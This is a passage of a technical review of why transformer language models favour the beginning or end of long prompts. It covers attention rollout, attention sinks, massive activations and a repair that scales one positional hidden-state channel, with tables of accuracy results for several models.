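| Qwen2.5-72B | RoPE | 0.62 | 0.11 | 0.66 | 0.12 |
| Qwen3-8B | RoPE | 0.62 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.04 |

The improvement from 0.62 to 0.09 partly reflects a weak baseline, because rollout without residual connections puts nearly all influence on the first token. Even a flat prediction would be at most 0.25 away from any symmetrical curve. A small distance also doesn't guarantee the right shape, as Herasimchyk and colleagues acknowledge. Still, for MPT-30B, a prediction that used no information about content was only 0.02 to 0.04 away from the measured curve on the shorter texts. This supports the idea that early tokens can keep their influence under ALiBi, although in a 256-token text the gentlest penalty never exceeds one point.

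The measured weights also gave the best predictions when the researchers replaced each input vector with zeros and recorded the change in the predicted token's score. The average distance in this test was 0.10, compared with 0.06 between the two ways of measuring influence.

A further experiment provides stronger evidence about the cause. Herasimchyk and colleagues multiplied what attention adds by 0.8 or 1.2 in six models, leaving the residual connection unchanged. Their theory predicts that weaker attention moves influence from the start of the text to the end, and that stronger attention does the opposite. All 24 changes went in the predicted direction, though four were too small to rule out chance. Most of the 24 were smaller than predicted. In Qwen3-8B, for instance, weaker attention raised the last 26 tokens' share of influence by 2.3 percentage points instead of the predicted 7.0.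 The researchers attribute the difference to later layers, whose attention also changes when their input does.

### The charge of circularity

Chowdhury objects that this theory is partly circular. It is meant to show that the architecture produces the bias, but it uses weights measured in trained models. If training shaped those weights, the predicted curve reflects training as well as architecture.

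Herasimchyk and colleagues stress that they measure the weights without looking at the influence curves they want to predict. This addresses the concern that they might have fitted the theory to the result, but not Chowdhury's point about the origin of the weights. That point matters more for RoPE than for ALiBi. The ALiBi predictions depend on training only through one number per layer, while the RoPE predictions also use average attention weights and value vectors, all of which come from training.

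Herasimchyk and colleagues also point out the limits of Chowdhury's model. It is a special case of theirs, with even attention and the same weight in every layer, and it too collapses onto the first token if the number of layers grows while α stays the same. Its rise at the end of the prompt is only one token wide, whereas trained models often have a broader one. Chowdhury's results are therefore better evidence for an architectural origin, while those of Herasimchyk and colleagues describe trained models better.

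Rahimi and colleagues found that scrambling the words hardly changed a model's positional preferences. Herasimchyk and colleagues cite this as a sign that the bias is architectural, but it doesn't settle whether the bias comes from architecture or training, because a model could also learn to prefer certain positions whatever words are there.

### Whether the architecture forces a U-shape

Chowdhury calls the effect a "structural inevitability" of deep models of this kind. Huan and Yuan (2026) are more cautious in *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers*, concluding that neither the mask nor the residual path is enough to force a U-shape. They treat the layers as a continuous process and trace the sensitivity of the model's error back to each input position. The mask can increase sensitivity to early tokens, because these affect more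 of what follows. The residual path can carry a preference for the end of the text back through the layers, but only if that preference already exists at the output. Huan and Yuan show that the error is less sensitive to the middle than to either end when the effects at both ends are strong enough and everything that favours the middle is sufficiently limited.

A three-token example from Herasimchyk and colleagues shows that the middle token can have the most influence. The second token gives 99% of its attention to itself, and the third gives 98% of its attention to the second. In the continuous version of rollout, with weights on attention that add up to 2, the three tokens' influences on the third token are 0.02, 0.84 and 0.14, respectively. The example has a causal mask and a residual path, and it meets the regularity condition for their proofs. Learned attention can thus change the pattern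 that the formula gives for an untrained model. In the same way, a model that has learned to attend strongly to "Lindqvist" in passage 3 could overcome the advantage of the outer tokens.

Layer normalisation may be another source of recency bias. Herasimchyk and colleagues summarise *LayerNorm Induces Recency Bias in Transformer Decoders* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) as showing that normalisation raises attention scores for recent tokens in the second layer of a simplified model, with or without residual connections. This result concerns scores within one layer, not total influence across all layers. Herasimchyk and colleagues do not model normalisation separately, and they take their close predictions for ALiBi models as a sign that they don't need to. However, the weights they measure come from models that use normalisation, so those weights could already reflect its effect.

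### From influence to correct answers

None of these researchers tested whether the curves they explain determine which passage a model answers from. Chowdhury states that his measure does not capture retrieval accuracy, and Herasimchyk and colleagues leave the connection to future work. There are several reasons to doubt that the connection is direct.

The first and last tokens of a prompt usually don't belong to a passage. Suppose a prompt has 2,000 tokens, with 40 for the instructions, 97 for each of 20 passages and 20 for the question. For an untrained model with 24 layers and an α of 0.05, Chowdhury's formula gives these shares of influence:

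| Part of the prompt | Share of influence |
|---|---|
| Instructions | 6.6% |
| Passage 1 | 8.1% |
| Passage 10 | 2.7% |
| Passage 20 | 1.8% |
| Final token of the question | 29% |

Passage 1 has three times as much influence as passage 10, so the formula could help explain why models favour the first passage. But passage 20 has the least influence, and the rise at the end is confined to the final token of the question. A preference for the last passage would have to come from something else, such as the positional encoding or the broader peak that develops in training.

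Herasimchyk and colleagues took their measurements on running text, which has no passages to choose between. Most of their texts were 256 tokens long, about as long as two retrieved passages. Their measures also don't distinguish helpful from harmful influence. If changing "Calder" in passage 1 strongly affects the output, "Calder" counts as influential whether the change makes the right answer more or less likely.

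A model can have a U-shaped influence curve and still be fairly even in accuracy across positions. Qwen3-8B is one of the two models that Herasimchyk and colleagues use to illustrate the U-shape. In Li and colleagues' test with 20 English passages, that model's accuracy varied by only 3.5 percentage points between positions. The comparison isn't exact, because the influence curve is for the base version of the model and the accuracy test used random distractors. But it suggests that a passage in the middle can have less influence than one at either end and still have enough for a correct answer.

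Some accuracy results fit the theory. Of the Llama 2 models that Liu and colleagues tested, only the two larger ones did well with the gold passage first. They have more layers, which should favour early tokens if the weight on attention stays similar. But they also differ from the smallest model in width and in what they could learn, and the smallest model favoured the first passage in shorter prompts.

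The experiment that made attention weaker or stronger could directly test whether the balance between attention and the residual path affects which passage a model prefers. With the output of attention at 80%, accuracy with the Lindqvist passage first should fall relative to accuracy with it last, and at 120% it should rise. If accuracy changed by the same amount in every position, the balance would affect how well the model reads but not which passage it prefers.

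## Attention sinks at the start of the prompt

In most trained language models, many attention heads give much of their weight to the first token of the prompt, whatever that token is. This token is called an attention sink. It is usually a start token (a marker that opens every text) or part of the instruction, so it comes before the first passage, and it passes on almost no information. Researchers still often cite sinks to explain why models favour the first passage, but only a few experiments have tested this explanation directly, and they used very small models or lists of words instead of passages.

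### What happens without the first tokens

Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, discovered sinks while trying to run models on endless text, such as a day-long conversation. A model caches the keys and values of earlier tokens so that it doesn't have to recompute them for every new token. Keeping only the most recent tokens stops the cache from growing, but the model's predictions collapsed once the first tokens of the text dropped out of the cache.

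Llama 2 13B had a perplexity of 5,158 on a book of 65,000 tokens when its cache held only the last 1,024 tokens. Perplexity was 5.40 when the cache held the first four tokens and the last 1,020. Replacing the first four tokens with line breaks raised it only to 5.60, so their meaning hardly mattered. Removing the initial tokens from the cache raised perplexity from 15 to 460 for MPT-7B, but only from 12 to 18 for Falcon-7B.

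In Llama 2 7B, the 4,096th token of a text often gave more than half of its attention to the first token, in every layer except the lowest two. Dropping the first token from the cache removes a large part of the sum that the softmax divides by, so the weights of all the remaining tokens jump to levels that did not occur in training.

### How a head does nothing

Xiao and colleagues attribute attention sinks to the softmax. A head's attention weights must add up to 1, so even when no token matches its query, the weight has to go somewhere. It does the least harm on a token whose value vector adds little to the hidden state.

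Suppose a head looks for the names of designers in a prompt with a start token and 1,000 other tokens. If none of the 1,000 match, each gets a score of 0. Without a sink, each gets a weight of 0.001, and the head adds the average of 1,000 unrelated value vectors to the hidden state. If the start token has a score of 8, it takes 0.75 of the weight, and if its value vector is also close to zero, the head's unwanted output shrinks to a quarter. If one of the other tokens is "Lindqvist", with a score of 10, that name gets a weight of 0.85 and the start token only 0.11. The sink therefore takes little of the weight when the head finds a good match.

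Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, 2025) studied a head in Gemma 7B that attends to apostrophes and otherwise to the start token. In that head, the start token had the shortest value vector and the apostrophe the longest. Gu, Pang and colleagues (*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, 2024) found that in Llama 3 8B the first token's key is also much shorter than other keys. That key still gets high attention scores because it points in nearly the same direction as the queries of later tokens.

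### Massive activations

The first token's hidden state is also unusual. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that a few of its channels have values thousands of times larger than normal. In one hidden state of Llama 2 7B, the largest value was 2,622 and the median was 0.2. The extreme values appeared in only two channels, at the first token and the first full stop or line break. They emerged abruptly in layer 2 and stayed almost constant until layer 30.

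After layer normalisation, the two extreme channels stand out and the rest are close to zero, so little remains of the token's original meaning. Later tokens' attention scores were slightly positive for the resulting keys and negative for many others, so attention concentrated on the tokens with massive activations. These tokens added nearly the same vector to the hidden states of later tokens throughout a text and across different texts.

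To test what the activations do, Sun and colleagues changed them in the layer where they first appear. Setting them to zero lowered Llama 2 7B's average accuracy on five tests from 68.95% to 36.75%, while setting them to their average values left it at 68.94%. The model's accuracy depends on these activations being large, but they contain practically no information about the particular prompt.

An attention sink can form without massive activations. Gu and colleagues gave each head an extra learnable key, paired with a value fixed at zero. About 73% of the heads used this key as their sink, and none used the first token. The model had no massive activations and predicted text as well as before.

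### A circuit in GPT-2

Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, traced the sink in the smallest GPT-2 model, with 124 million parameters, to three components. One is the query bias, a vector b that each head adds to every query. It splits the attention score into two parts:

score(i, j) = (query without bias)ᵢ · kⱼ / √d + b · kⱼ / √d

The second part doesn't depend on i, so token j gets the same bonus from every token that can attend to it. This real bonus resembles the invented one that changed "Lindqvist" to "Calder" in the three-token example, but it goes to the first token of the text, not the first passage.

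The bonus is large for the first token because of the other two components. GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position to the token's starting vector. The first layer's feed-forward network (MLP) turns the vector for position 1 into one with extreme values in three channels. The key projection, the matrix that produces keys, then turns these channels into a key that points in a similar direction to the query bias.

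The researchers tested this account on 300 texts of 40 tokens each. They measured how much attention tokens in the second half of a text gave to the first token, averaged over the heads in layers 4 to 11:

| Change to the model | Attention to the first token |
|---|---|
| None | 56.3% |
| Remove the query bias | 25.1% |
| Give position 1 the vector for position 2 | 1.7% |
| Swap the MLP-processed position signals of positions 1 and 2 | 3.5% |
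| Swap the unprocessed position signals instead | 55.7% |
| Erase the first token's own vector but keep its position | 56.1% |
| Skip all feed-forward networks | 28.3% |
| Remove all position vectors | 9.9% |
| Erase the three extreme channels in the key projection | 36.7% |
| Erase three random channels in the key projection | 56.3% |

These results are good evidence that the sink in GPT-2 depends on position and not on which token comes first. No change to a single component removed the sink completely, so other components must contribute as well.

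Sinks must form differently in other models. Many have no query bias, and Gu and colleagues found sinks in a model they trained without positional encoding, where only the causal mask can distinguish the first token.

### When sinks form

Gu and colleagues trained models with about 60 million parameters under different conditions. They counted a head as having a sink if the first token received more than 30% of the attention on average. Sinks appeared after 1,000 to 2,000 training steps and were rarer with a low learning rate or too little training data. They occurred in 18% to 21% of heads whether the model used RoPE, ALiBi or no positional encoding.

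The sink's location depended on the training data. When the first two tokens of every training text were random, the sink moved mostly to the second token. When the researchers put the same token in second or third place in every text, that token became the sink.

To test the softmax explanation, researchers replaced the softmax with a function that gives each token a weight between 0 and 1 without making the weights add up to 1. The share of heads with a sink fell from 18.2% to 0.4%, and the model predicted text slightly better. When they rescaled the new weights to add up to 1, sinks returned in 30.2% of heads. In models with 1 billion parameters, replacing the softmax lowered the share from 45.1% to 2.5%, but the models predicted text slightly worse.

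All these models had a causal mask, so the mask alone doesn't produce sinks. Chowdhury overstates the effect of the first token's position when he describes sinks as its inevitable result. Early tokens already had extra influence in his own untrained networks, but sinks develop only during training.

### Sinks as a guard against mixing

Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues argue that models learn sinks because too much attention between tokens is harmful. Each layer blends information from different tokens, and after many layers the hidden states can become too similar to tell apart. A head that gives most of its weight to the start token adds little to this blending.

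Researchers changed one word in a text, such as "greatest" to "best", and tracked how far the change spread through Gemma 7B's hidden states. The change spread much more when they removed the start token. But removing this token can break a model that depends on it. In one of the small models they trained, with a start token at the beginning of every text, removing it raised the prediction loss from 2.69 to 7.56. Some of the extra spread in Gemma may therefore come from general damage to the model.

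Other results fit the theory without that problem. Models trained on 128-token texts had almost no sinks, and models trained on longer texts had more, even though the total amount of training text was the same. In the Llama 3.1 family, 46% of heads gave the start token over 0.8 of their attention in the 8-billion-parameter model, 73% in the 70-billion model and 78% in the 405-billion model.

### Why a sink need not favour the first passage

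Wang, Xiong and colleagues attribute primacy largely to sinks. They call the first of 20 passages the "sink position" and assume that the sink overlaps with a gold passage placed there. Herasimchyk and colleagues use "attention sinks" almost as a synonym for primacy bias. Both groups treat attention to the first token as if it were attention to the first passage.

If the prompt begins with a start token, the causal mask prevents that token from attending to any passage. Its hidden state is the same in every prompt, so attending to it gives the model no information about Ines Calder. Attending to a sink in the instruction doesn't help either, because the instruction comes before passage 1.

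A sink outside the passages can't change their relative weights within a head either. The softmax divides every weight by the same sum, so the ratio between two tokens depends only on their own scores:

weight(i, j) / weight(i, k) = exp(score(i, j) − score(i, k))

If "Calder" and "Lindqvist" would get 0.2 and 0.4 of the attention without the sink, and the sink takes half of the attention, they get 0.1 and 0.2, which is the same ratio. The sink could still change the ratio indirectly, because weaker attention in one layer changes the hidden states that the next layer receives.

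According to attention rollout, this indirect effect should reduce the first passage's advantage. For example, a two-layer model might process three tokens, A, B and C, giving equal weight to attention and to the residual connection. If each token spreads its attention evenly over itself and earlier tokens, A has 35% more influence on C than B has, because information from A can also travel through B. Adding a start token that takes 80% of the attention in both layers reduces A's lead over B to 9%, because the sink weakens the two-step routes more than the direct ones. Influence can thus collapse onto the first token of the prompt, as Wu and colleagues' theorem predicts for models without residual connections, while passage 1 loses much of its lead over the other passages.

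Real models don't follow this simple calculation exactly, but their behaviour also counts against a direct link between the sink and a preference for the first passage. Gu and colleagues found a sink in over 90% of Llama 2 7B's attention heads, and Xiao and colleagues found it even in long texts. Yet the model favoured the last passage in Liu and colleagues' test and the first in Hutter and colleagues'. The sink may contribute to a preference for the first passage, but it isn't enough to produce one.

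Xiao and colleagues also showed that sinks, though they keep the model stable, don't preserve the content of early text that has dropped out of the cache. On HotpotQA, Llama 2 7B scored 24.9 with the first 1,750 and last 1,750 tokens in its cache, but 21.6 with the first four and last 3,496.

### When the sink lies inside a passage

The argument is weaker if a prompt starts directly with passage 1 and has no start token, because the first token of the passage can then become the sink. Suppose the prompt has 20 passages of 100 tokens, and a head gives half its attention to the first token and spreads the rest evenly. Passage 1 then gets an average of 0.00525 per token, and every other passage gets 0.00025. Passage 1 appears to get 21 times as much attention, although 99 of its 100 tokens get no more than the tokens in other passages.

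Sinks on punctuation could have a similar effect. Sun and colleagues found massive activations in Mistral-7B and Llama 2 70B at the first token and at full stops, commas, line breaks and words such as "and" and "of". In such models, some sinks may fall inside the first few passages. This could help explain why the U-shape disappeared when Yi and colleagues deleted punctuation and passage labels, but they didn't measure how much of the attention had gone to those tokens.

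Hsieh and colleagues measure attention only to the tokens inside each passage, so attention to a start token or instruction doesn't contribute to their U-shape. Sinks inside passages would contribute, and they could raise the measured attention to a passage without making the model more likely to answer from it.

### Direct tests

Deleting the start token can damage the whole model, so it isn't a fair test of whether sinks cause first-passage answers. One alternative is to reduce the first token's attention weight. According to *Position Bias Correction is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting* (2026), Qiang and colleagues (2025) argue that the "initial saliency" of the first token contributes to the U-shape, and propose scaling its weight directly. If the other weights then grow to keep the total constant, every passage gains in the same proportion within that layer. Better answers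 alone wouldn't confirm that sinks cause first-passage answers, since the model might be using all passages more. The gap between the first and middle passages would also have to shrink.

The best evidence for a causal link comes from Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Lost in the Middle: An Emergent Property from Information Retrieval Demands in LLMs*. They trained GPT-2 models and a Llama model with 1 billion parameters from scratch on lists of 64 items. In one task, the models had to repeat a whole list of nouns in any order, and they tended to begin with the first items. In a second task, they had to repeat only the last one to seven items, and they did better with the most recent ones. Disrupting the sinks removed the preference for the first items and made the models worse at repeating the whole list, but had no effect on the second task.

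In these models, the preference for early items depends on sinks. But the same intervention also damaged recall of the whole list, so the preference may have disappeared because the models lost some of their ability to retrieve distant items. Starting recall with the first item is also different from choosing the wrong one of several plausible passages. A recurrent network, which reads a list one item at a time, also showed a strong preference for early items, but a model that could attend in both directions did not. Processing items in order may therefore be more important than having a sink.

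Models with weak sinks offer another test. In *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, Rizwan, Abdus Salam and Uddin (2026) report that Qiu and colleagues (2025) added a gate to a model with 15 billion parameters. The gate can scale a head's output down to almost nothing, so the head no longer needs a sink. Attention to the first token fell from 46.7% to 4.8%, and the score on a long-context benchmark with 128,000 tokens rose from 31.7 to 58.8. That is an overall score, so we can't tell from it whether the model used early and middle text more evenly.

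*Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) describes a similar reduction in two matched versions of Pythia-410M, one with a gate and one without. If sinks cause first-passage answers, moving the gold passage to the front should help the gated version less than the ungated one.

Rizwan and colleagues ran a small version of this comparison, using models with about 1 million parameters that had to find one of four key-value pairs among filler symbols. Adding a gate lowered attention to the first token only from 31.6% to 26.1%, perhaps because 1,500 training steps were too few for the model to learn to close it. Recall was 10.9 percentage points better near the start than near the end without the gate, and 15.9 points better with it. Both figures varied by more than 13 points between training runs, so the difference between them could easily be due to chance.

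Changing the training objective had a much larger effect on the sink. When the researchers trained the model to predict only the final answer instead of every token, attention to the first token fell from 31.6% to 4.9%. Recall hardly changed, at 33.3% compared with 32.0%. They conclude that sinks and position bias are separate problems. This fits the other evidence, but the models had barely learned the task, since guessing among the four values would give 25%.

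## Hidden-state channels that carry position

The causal mask affects tokens inside the passages as well as the first token of the prompt. Later tokens can attend to more tokens than earlier ones can, and this difference leaves information about position in their hidden states. Yu and colleagues found single channels whose values rise or fall steadily through the prompt. By changing one of them, they could make Mistral-7B attend to a different item, and scaling one channel raised the average accuracy of several models. But scaling failed in some cases, and other research suggests that position is spread over more than one channel.

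### How the mask records position

Suppose an attention head spreads its weight evenly over the current token and all earlier ones, and that one channel of the value vector is 1 for the start token and 0 for every other token. The head's output in that channel is then 1/i for the token at position i. If "Calder" is the 50th token of the bridge prompt and "Lindqvist" the 250th, the outputs are 0.02 and 0.004. The residual connection keeps these numbers in the hidden state, where later layers can use them, even in a model without positional encodings.

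Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, found that language models trained without positional encodings were competitive with standard ones. Using probes, which are small models trained to read a property from hidden states, they could recover a token's absolute position throughout the network. They conjecture that the language models estimate how many tokens come before the current one.

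Even an untrained network's hidden states can carry position. In *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models*, Chi, Fan and colleagues (2023) ran probes on a causal transformer with random, frozen weights and random input vectors. The probes recovered position, more accurately when the network had more layers. The information comes from the variance of attention's output. If a head averages i independent random numbers with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, the average has a variance of 1/i, so later tokens, which average over more numbers, tend to get values closer to zero.

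This mechanism depends on the causal mask. Without a mask or positional encoding, no layer can take position into account, according to *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025). Vision transformers provide a test because their tokens, which are image patches, can attend in every direction. *How Vision Transformers Represent Position* (2026) reports that probes on four such models did no better than chance once the researchers removed RoPE's rotations.

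A causal mask gives a model less information about position than a positional encoding does. Wu and colleagues trained small networks on data that favoured either the beginning or the end of a sequence. Networks with a causal mask and no positional encoding learned only the preference for the beginning, while those with RoPE or a sine-based encoding learned both. Kim, Liu and colleagues (2025) prove in *Behind RoPE* that the mask alone can make attention scores depend on position, and find that the resulting pattern tends to favour nearby tokens. The two results are compatible because influence can accumulate at the start of the prompt over many layers even if each layer favours nearby tokens.

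### Separating position from content

*Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors* (2024) splits each hidden state into two parts:

hidden state of token t in text s = positional vector of place t + content of token t in text s

The positional vector at a given position is the same in every text, so averaging the hidden states at that position over many texts estimates it. Suppose a channel has the values 0.9, 0.4 and 0.5 at position 100 in three texts, and 0.1, 0.5 and 0.0 at position 500. The averages are 0.6 and 0.2, so the estimated positional part falls, even though the value rises in the second text.

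*Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context* (2023) uses a similar decomposition and reports a consistent geometry, including a spiral shape. Along a spiral, several channels change at once, and some rise and then fall. Yu and colleagues looked for a special case, channels whose values only rise or only fall as position increases.

### Hiding earlier pairs from the right one

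To test whether this record contributes to position bias, Yu and colleagues gave Mistral-7B lists of 50 key-value pairs and varied the position of the gold pair, the one containing the answer. In layers 2 to 8 (the appendix gives 1 to 8), they cropped the mask so that the gold pair's tokens could attend only to one another and to the first token of the prompt. In the 1/i example, a token at position 250 that can attend only to itself and the start token would get 0.5 instead of 0.004. Cropping should therefore make the gold pair resemble the first pair in the list. They then measured the last token's attention in layers 15 to 20, where they had left the mask unchanged.

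Attention to the gold pair increased at every position in the list, and so did accuracy. A gold pair in the middle received almost as much attention as one at the beginning.

For comparison, the researchers left the mask alone and changed the position numbers that RoPE used for the gold pair. Giving it the last pair's numbers helped somewhat, but accuracy in the middle stayed below accuracy at the ends. Giving it the first pair's numbers lowered both attention and accuracy when the gold pair was near the end. This fits the decay account, since the change makes a nearby pair look distant. When only the early layers used the new numbers, attention in the later layers hardly changed. It thus seems that position information from the mask travels through the hidden states, while RoPE acts mostly within each layer.

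The test is good evidence that early layers add something to the hidden states that later affects retrieval, but it is less clear that they add position. Cropping also stops the gold pair from mixing with the random strings before it, which could make its key easier to match. Cropping the mask for a wrong pair would help separate the two explanations, because the wrong pair should also attract attention if position is the cause.

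Cropping can't be the fix in any case, because nobody knows in advance where the needed information is, as Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) note in the first version of *Mitigate Position Bias in Large Language Models via Scaling a Single Dimension*.

### Searching for positional channels

Yu and colleagues therefore looked for a part of the hidden state that they could change without this knowledge. They averaged a model's hidden states over 2,000 random strings of 1,000 tokens, ignored the first 30 positions because of their extreme values, and fitted a cubic curve to each channel in each layer. Writing h(p) for the curve's value at position p, they called a channel monotonic in a layer if

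h′(p) > 0 for all p, or h′(p) < 0 for all p

They kept the channels that met this condition in more than a quarter of the layers, which usually left dozens or hundreds. They then ranked these by smoothness, averaged over the layers:

smoothness score = ∫ |h″(p)|² dp

A straight line scores 0, and a curve with many bends scores high. Finally, they scaled each of the ten smoothest channels in turn and chose the one whose scaling gave the lowest loss on 100 key-value retrieval examples, with the gold pair in different positions. The search takes about ten minutes, whereas trying every channel of a 7-billion-parameter model would take nearly three days.

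The selected channel was 213 in Mistral-7B and 2,393 in both Llama 2 7B and Vicuna-7B, a fine-tuned version of Llama 2. Positional channels also appeared in MPT-30B, which uses ALiBi, and in a version of TinyLlama without positional encoding. The trend could begin right after the first attention step and became clearer in later layers.

To find out where channel 213 gets its values, the researchers stopped tokens 400 to 600 of random texts from attending to the first 400 tokens. This sharply reduced the channel's values at tokens 400 to 600. Lowering the same tokens' position numbers by 200 had only a minor effect, so the channel mainly reflects the attention mask.

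### Changing one channel at one pair

Yu and colleagues used a list of 50 pairs in which the 26th was the gold pair, and subtracted 0.3 from channel 213 in layers 15 to 20 at the tokens of a single pair. Attention to the edited pair rose above attention to the first pair, whether they edited the gold pair or the 36th, which was a wrong one.

A simplified formula that leaves out layer normalisation and RoPE shows how one number can do this. A key is a sum over channels, and channel 213 contributes its value times a fixed column w of the key matrix. Its part of the attention score is therefore

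contribution of channel 213 = value of the channel × (q · w) / √d

If the last factor, (q · w) / √d, is −5, subtracting 0.3 raises the token's score by 1.5 and multiplies its weight relative to the other tokens by about 4.5.

The result for the 36th pair is more informative because this pair had the wrong key, so the extra attention can't come from a better match with the question. But Yu and colleagues report only attention for this test, so it doesn't show whether the model then gave the wrong pair's value. They also didn't subtract 0.3 from an unrelated channel, which might change attention too if that channel's column in the key matrix is large enough.

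### Scaling the channel for the last token

The repair multiplies the chosen channel by a factor s, but only when the model computes the last token's attention. Let f(h) be the hidden state h after this multiplication, W_Q and W_K the query and key matrices, and P the model's positional encoding. Then

q̄ = P(W_Q f(h_last), last position)

k̄ⱼ = P(W_K f(hⱼ), position j)

weight(last, j) = exp(q̄ · k̄ⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(q̄ · k̄ₘ / √d)

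The value vectors stay the same, and all earlier tokens compute their attention as usual. In early experiments, scaling the channel everywhere made the models unstable. The final version scales it only in the middle layers, for example layers 10 to 25 of 32, which Yu and colleagues chose by trial and error.

Suppose the channel has a value of −0.6 in passage 1 and −0.2 in passage 5, and that (q · w) / √d is again −5. The channel then adds 3 points to scores in passage 1 and 1 point in passage 5, which gives passage 1 an advantage of 7.4 to 1 in attention if all else is equal. A factor of 0.5 reduces this to 2.7 to 1, and a factor of 0 removes it. A factor of −1 reverses it, so that passage 5 gets 7.4 times as much. (The repair also scales the channel in the query, which this example ignores.)

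Vicuna-7B behaved roughly this way when the researchers varied the factor between 2 and −2 on lists of 100 pairs. Factors above 1 moved attention towards the beginning, and negative factors moved it towards the end. Attention was fairly even at factors between 0.5 and −1, where average accuracy was also highest. This gradual response is better evidence for the channel's role than the result of a single edit, though it comes from one model.

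### Results by position

The main tests used questions from Google's Natural Questions, each with 20 passages, and lists of 140 key-value pairs. The tables show percent accuracy before and after scaling. The last column gives the average with Ms-PoE, which rescales RoPE's distances separately for each head.

Natural Questions, by position of the gold passage:

| Model | 1 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | Average | Ms-PoE |
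|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32.4 → 33.6 | 23.8 → 34.0 | 30.6 → 40.6 | 31.6 → 43.0 | 38.2 → 51.8 | 31.3 → 40.6 | 35.1 |
| Llama 2 13B | 45.2 → 50.6 | 39.6 → 43.4 | 40.4 → 45.0 | 44.2 → 49.4 | 51.0 → 58.2 | 44.1 → 49.3 | 46.0 |
| Vicuna-7B | 70.4 → 63.8 | 54.8 → 57.6 | 46.8 → 53.6 | 45.8 → 51.2 | 47.8 → 55.6 | 53.1 → 56.4 | 53.6 |
| Vicuna-13B | 67.4 → 67.4 | 48.2 → 51.4 | 45.2 → 47.6 | 45.6 → 48.8 | 44.4 → 48.0 | 50.2 → 52.7 | 51.6 |
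| Mistral-7B | 57.2 → 61.2 | 55.0 → 56.4 | 61.2 → 63.2 | 61.6 → 59.8 | 62.6 → 64.0 | 59.5 → 60.9 | 60.4 |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 29.6 → 35.4 | 25.2 → 31.4 | 28.2 → 36.0 | 29.6 → 35.4 | 27.4 → 35.0 | 28.0 → 34.6 | 30.3 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 72.4 → 67.4 | 53.8 → 55.2 | 52.2 → 53.6 | 51.2 → 56.0 | 54.4 → 59.4 | 56.8 → 58.3 | 52.0 |
| MPT-30B | 75.6 → 75.0 | 49.6 → 48.8 | 39.0 → 41.6 | 33.4 → 40.6 | 39.6 → 44.0 | 47.4 → 50.0 | – |

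Average accuracy rose for all eight models, but position bias did not always fall. Llama 2 7B had the largest gain, from 31.3% to 40.6%, yet the gap between its best and worst positions grew from 14.4 to 18.2 points because it already favoured the last passage and the repair helped most there. The gap also grew for Llama 2 13B. Gemma improved by 6 to 8 points in every position, so its accuracy remained about as uneven as before.

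The repair reduced the bias of the four models that strongly favoured the first passage. The gap fell from 24.6 to 12.6 points for Vicuna-7B, from 21.2 to 13.8 for Qwen1.5-7B, from 42.2 to 34.4 for MPT-30B and from 23.0 to 19.8 for Vicuna-13B. These results suggest that scaling the channel mostly shifts a model's bias towards the end, which makes accuracy more even only if the model favoured the beginning.

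Key-value retrieval, by position of the gold pair in the list:

| Model | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Average | Ms-PoE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 77.6 → 63.6 | 24.6 → 38.0 | 62.0 → 82.2 | 35.6 → 40.6 | 78.0 → 94.6 | 55.6 → 63.8 | 57.6 |
| Llama 2 13B | 74.2 → 41.2 | 39.0 → 17.0 | 70.4 → 49.6 | 84.4 → 76.8 | 86.8 → 84.8 | 71.0 → 53.9 | 56.7 |
| Vicuna-7B | 98.4 → 95.4 | 0.8 → 22.0 | 0.2 → 12.6 | 0.2 → 5.2 | 0.2 → 20.4 | 20.0 → 31.1 | 32.3 |
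| Vicuna-13B | 95.6 → 97.2 | 74.2 → 83.4 | 64.2 → 80.8 | 58.8 → 68.8 | 18.2 → 35.4 | 62.2 → 73.1 | 69.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 99.8 → 97.6 | 93.0 → 93.2 | 89.0 → 90.6 | 95.0 → 95.6 | 94.2 → 93.8 | 94.2 → 94.2 | 95.0 |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 98.6 → 97.6 | 67.0 → 95.8 | 62.4 → 97.6 | 83.4 → 96.8 | 100.0 → 99.6 | 82.3 → 97.5 | 0.0 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 100.0 → 97.2 | 97.2 → 95.6 | 84.6 → 98.8 | 60.0 → 76.6 | 56.4 → 94.4 | 79.6 → 92.5 | 2.2 |
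| MPT-30B | 71.4 → 99.0 | 34.8 → 65.8 | 31.6 → 48.6 | 41.6 → 46.6 | 74.0 → 69.4 | 50.7 → 65.9 | – |

Gemma improved most clearly, as its dip in the middle almost disappeared. Llama 2 13B was the clearest failure, and its average fell from 71.0% to 53.9%. It lost 33 points at the beginning and only 2 at the end, as one would expect if a factor of −1 pushed attention too far from the start. The search could not avoid this because it was limited to the factors 0.5, 0, −0.5 and −1, none of which leaves the model unchanged.

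Llama 2's results on this task are hard to interpret for another reason. The prompts averaged about 10,000 tokens, more than twice Llama 2's context window, and Yu and colleagues cut the middle out of prompts that were too long. That should have removed a gold pair in the middle, yet the unmodified 7-billion-parameter model found it 62.0% of the time.

In MPT-30B, setting the positional channel to zero raised accuracy by 27.6 points when the relevant passage was at the beginning and lowered it by 4.6 points when the passage was at the end, so the channel does not simply favour the beginning.

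For Mistral-7B, the model in which Yu and colleagues had demonstrated the mechanism, the average did not change. The model had scored at least 89% in every position before the repair, so it had little room to improve. But the 50-pair test had shown a deep dip in the middle for the same model, so the two tests must have differed in more than length. On Natural Questions, Mistral-7B gained 1.4 points, or about seven of the 500 questions per position.

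### Ms-PoE on the same tests

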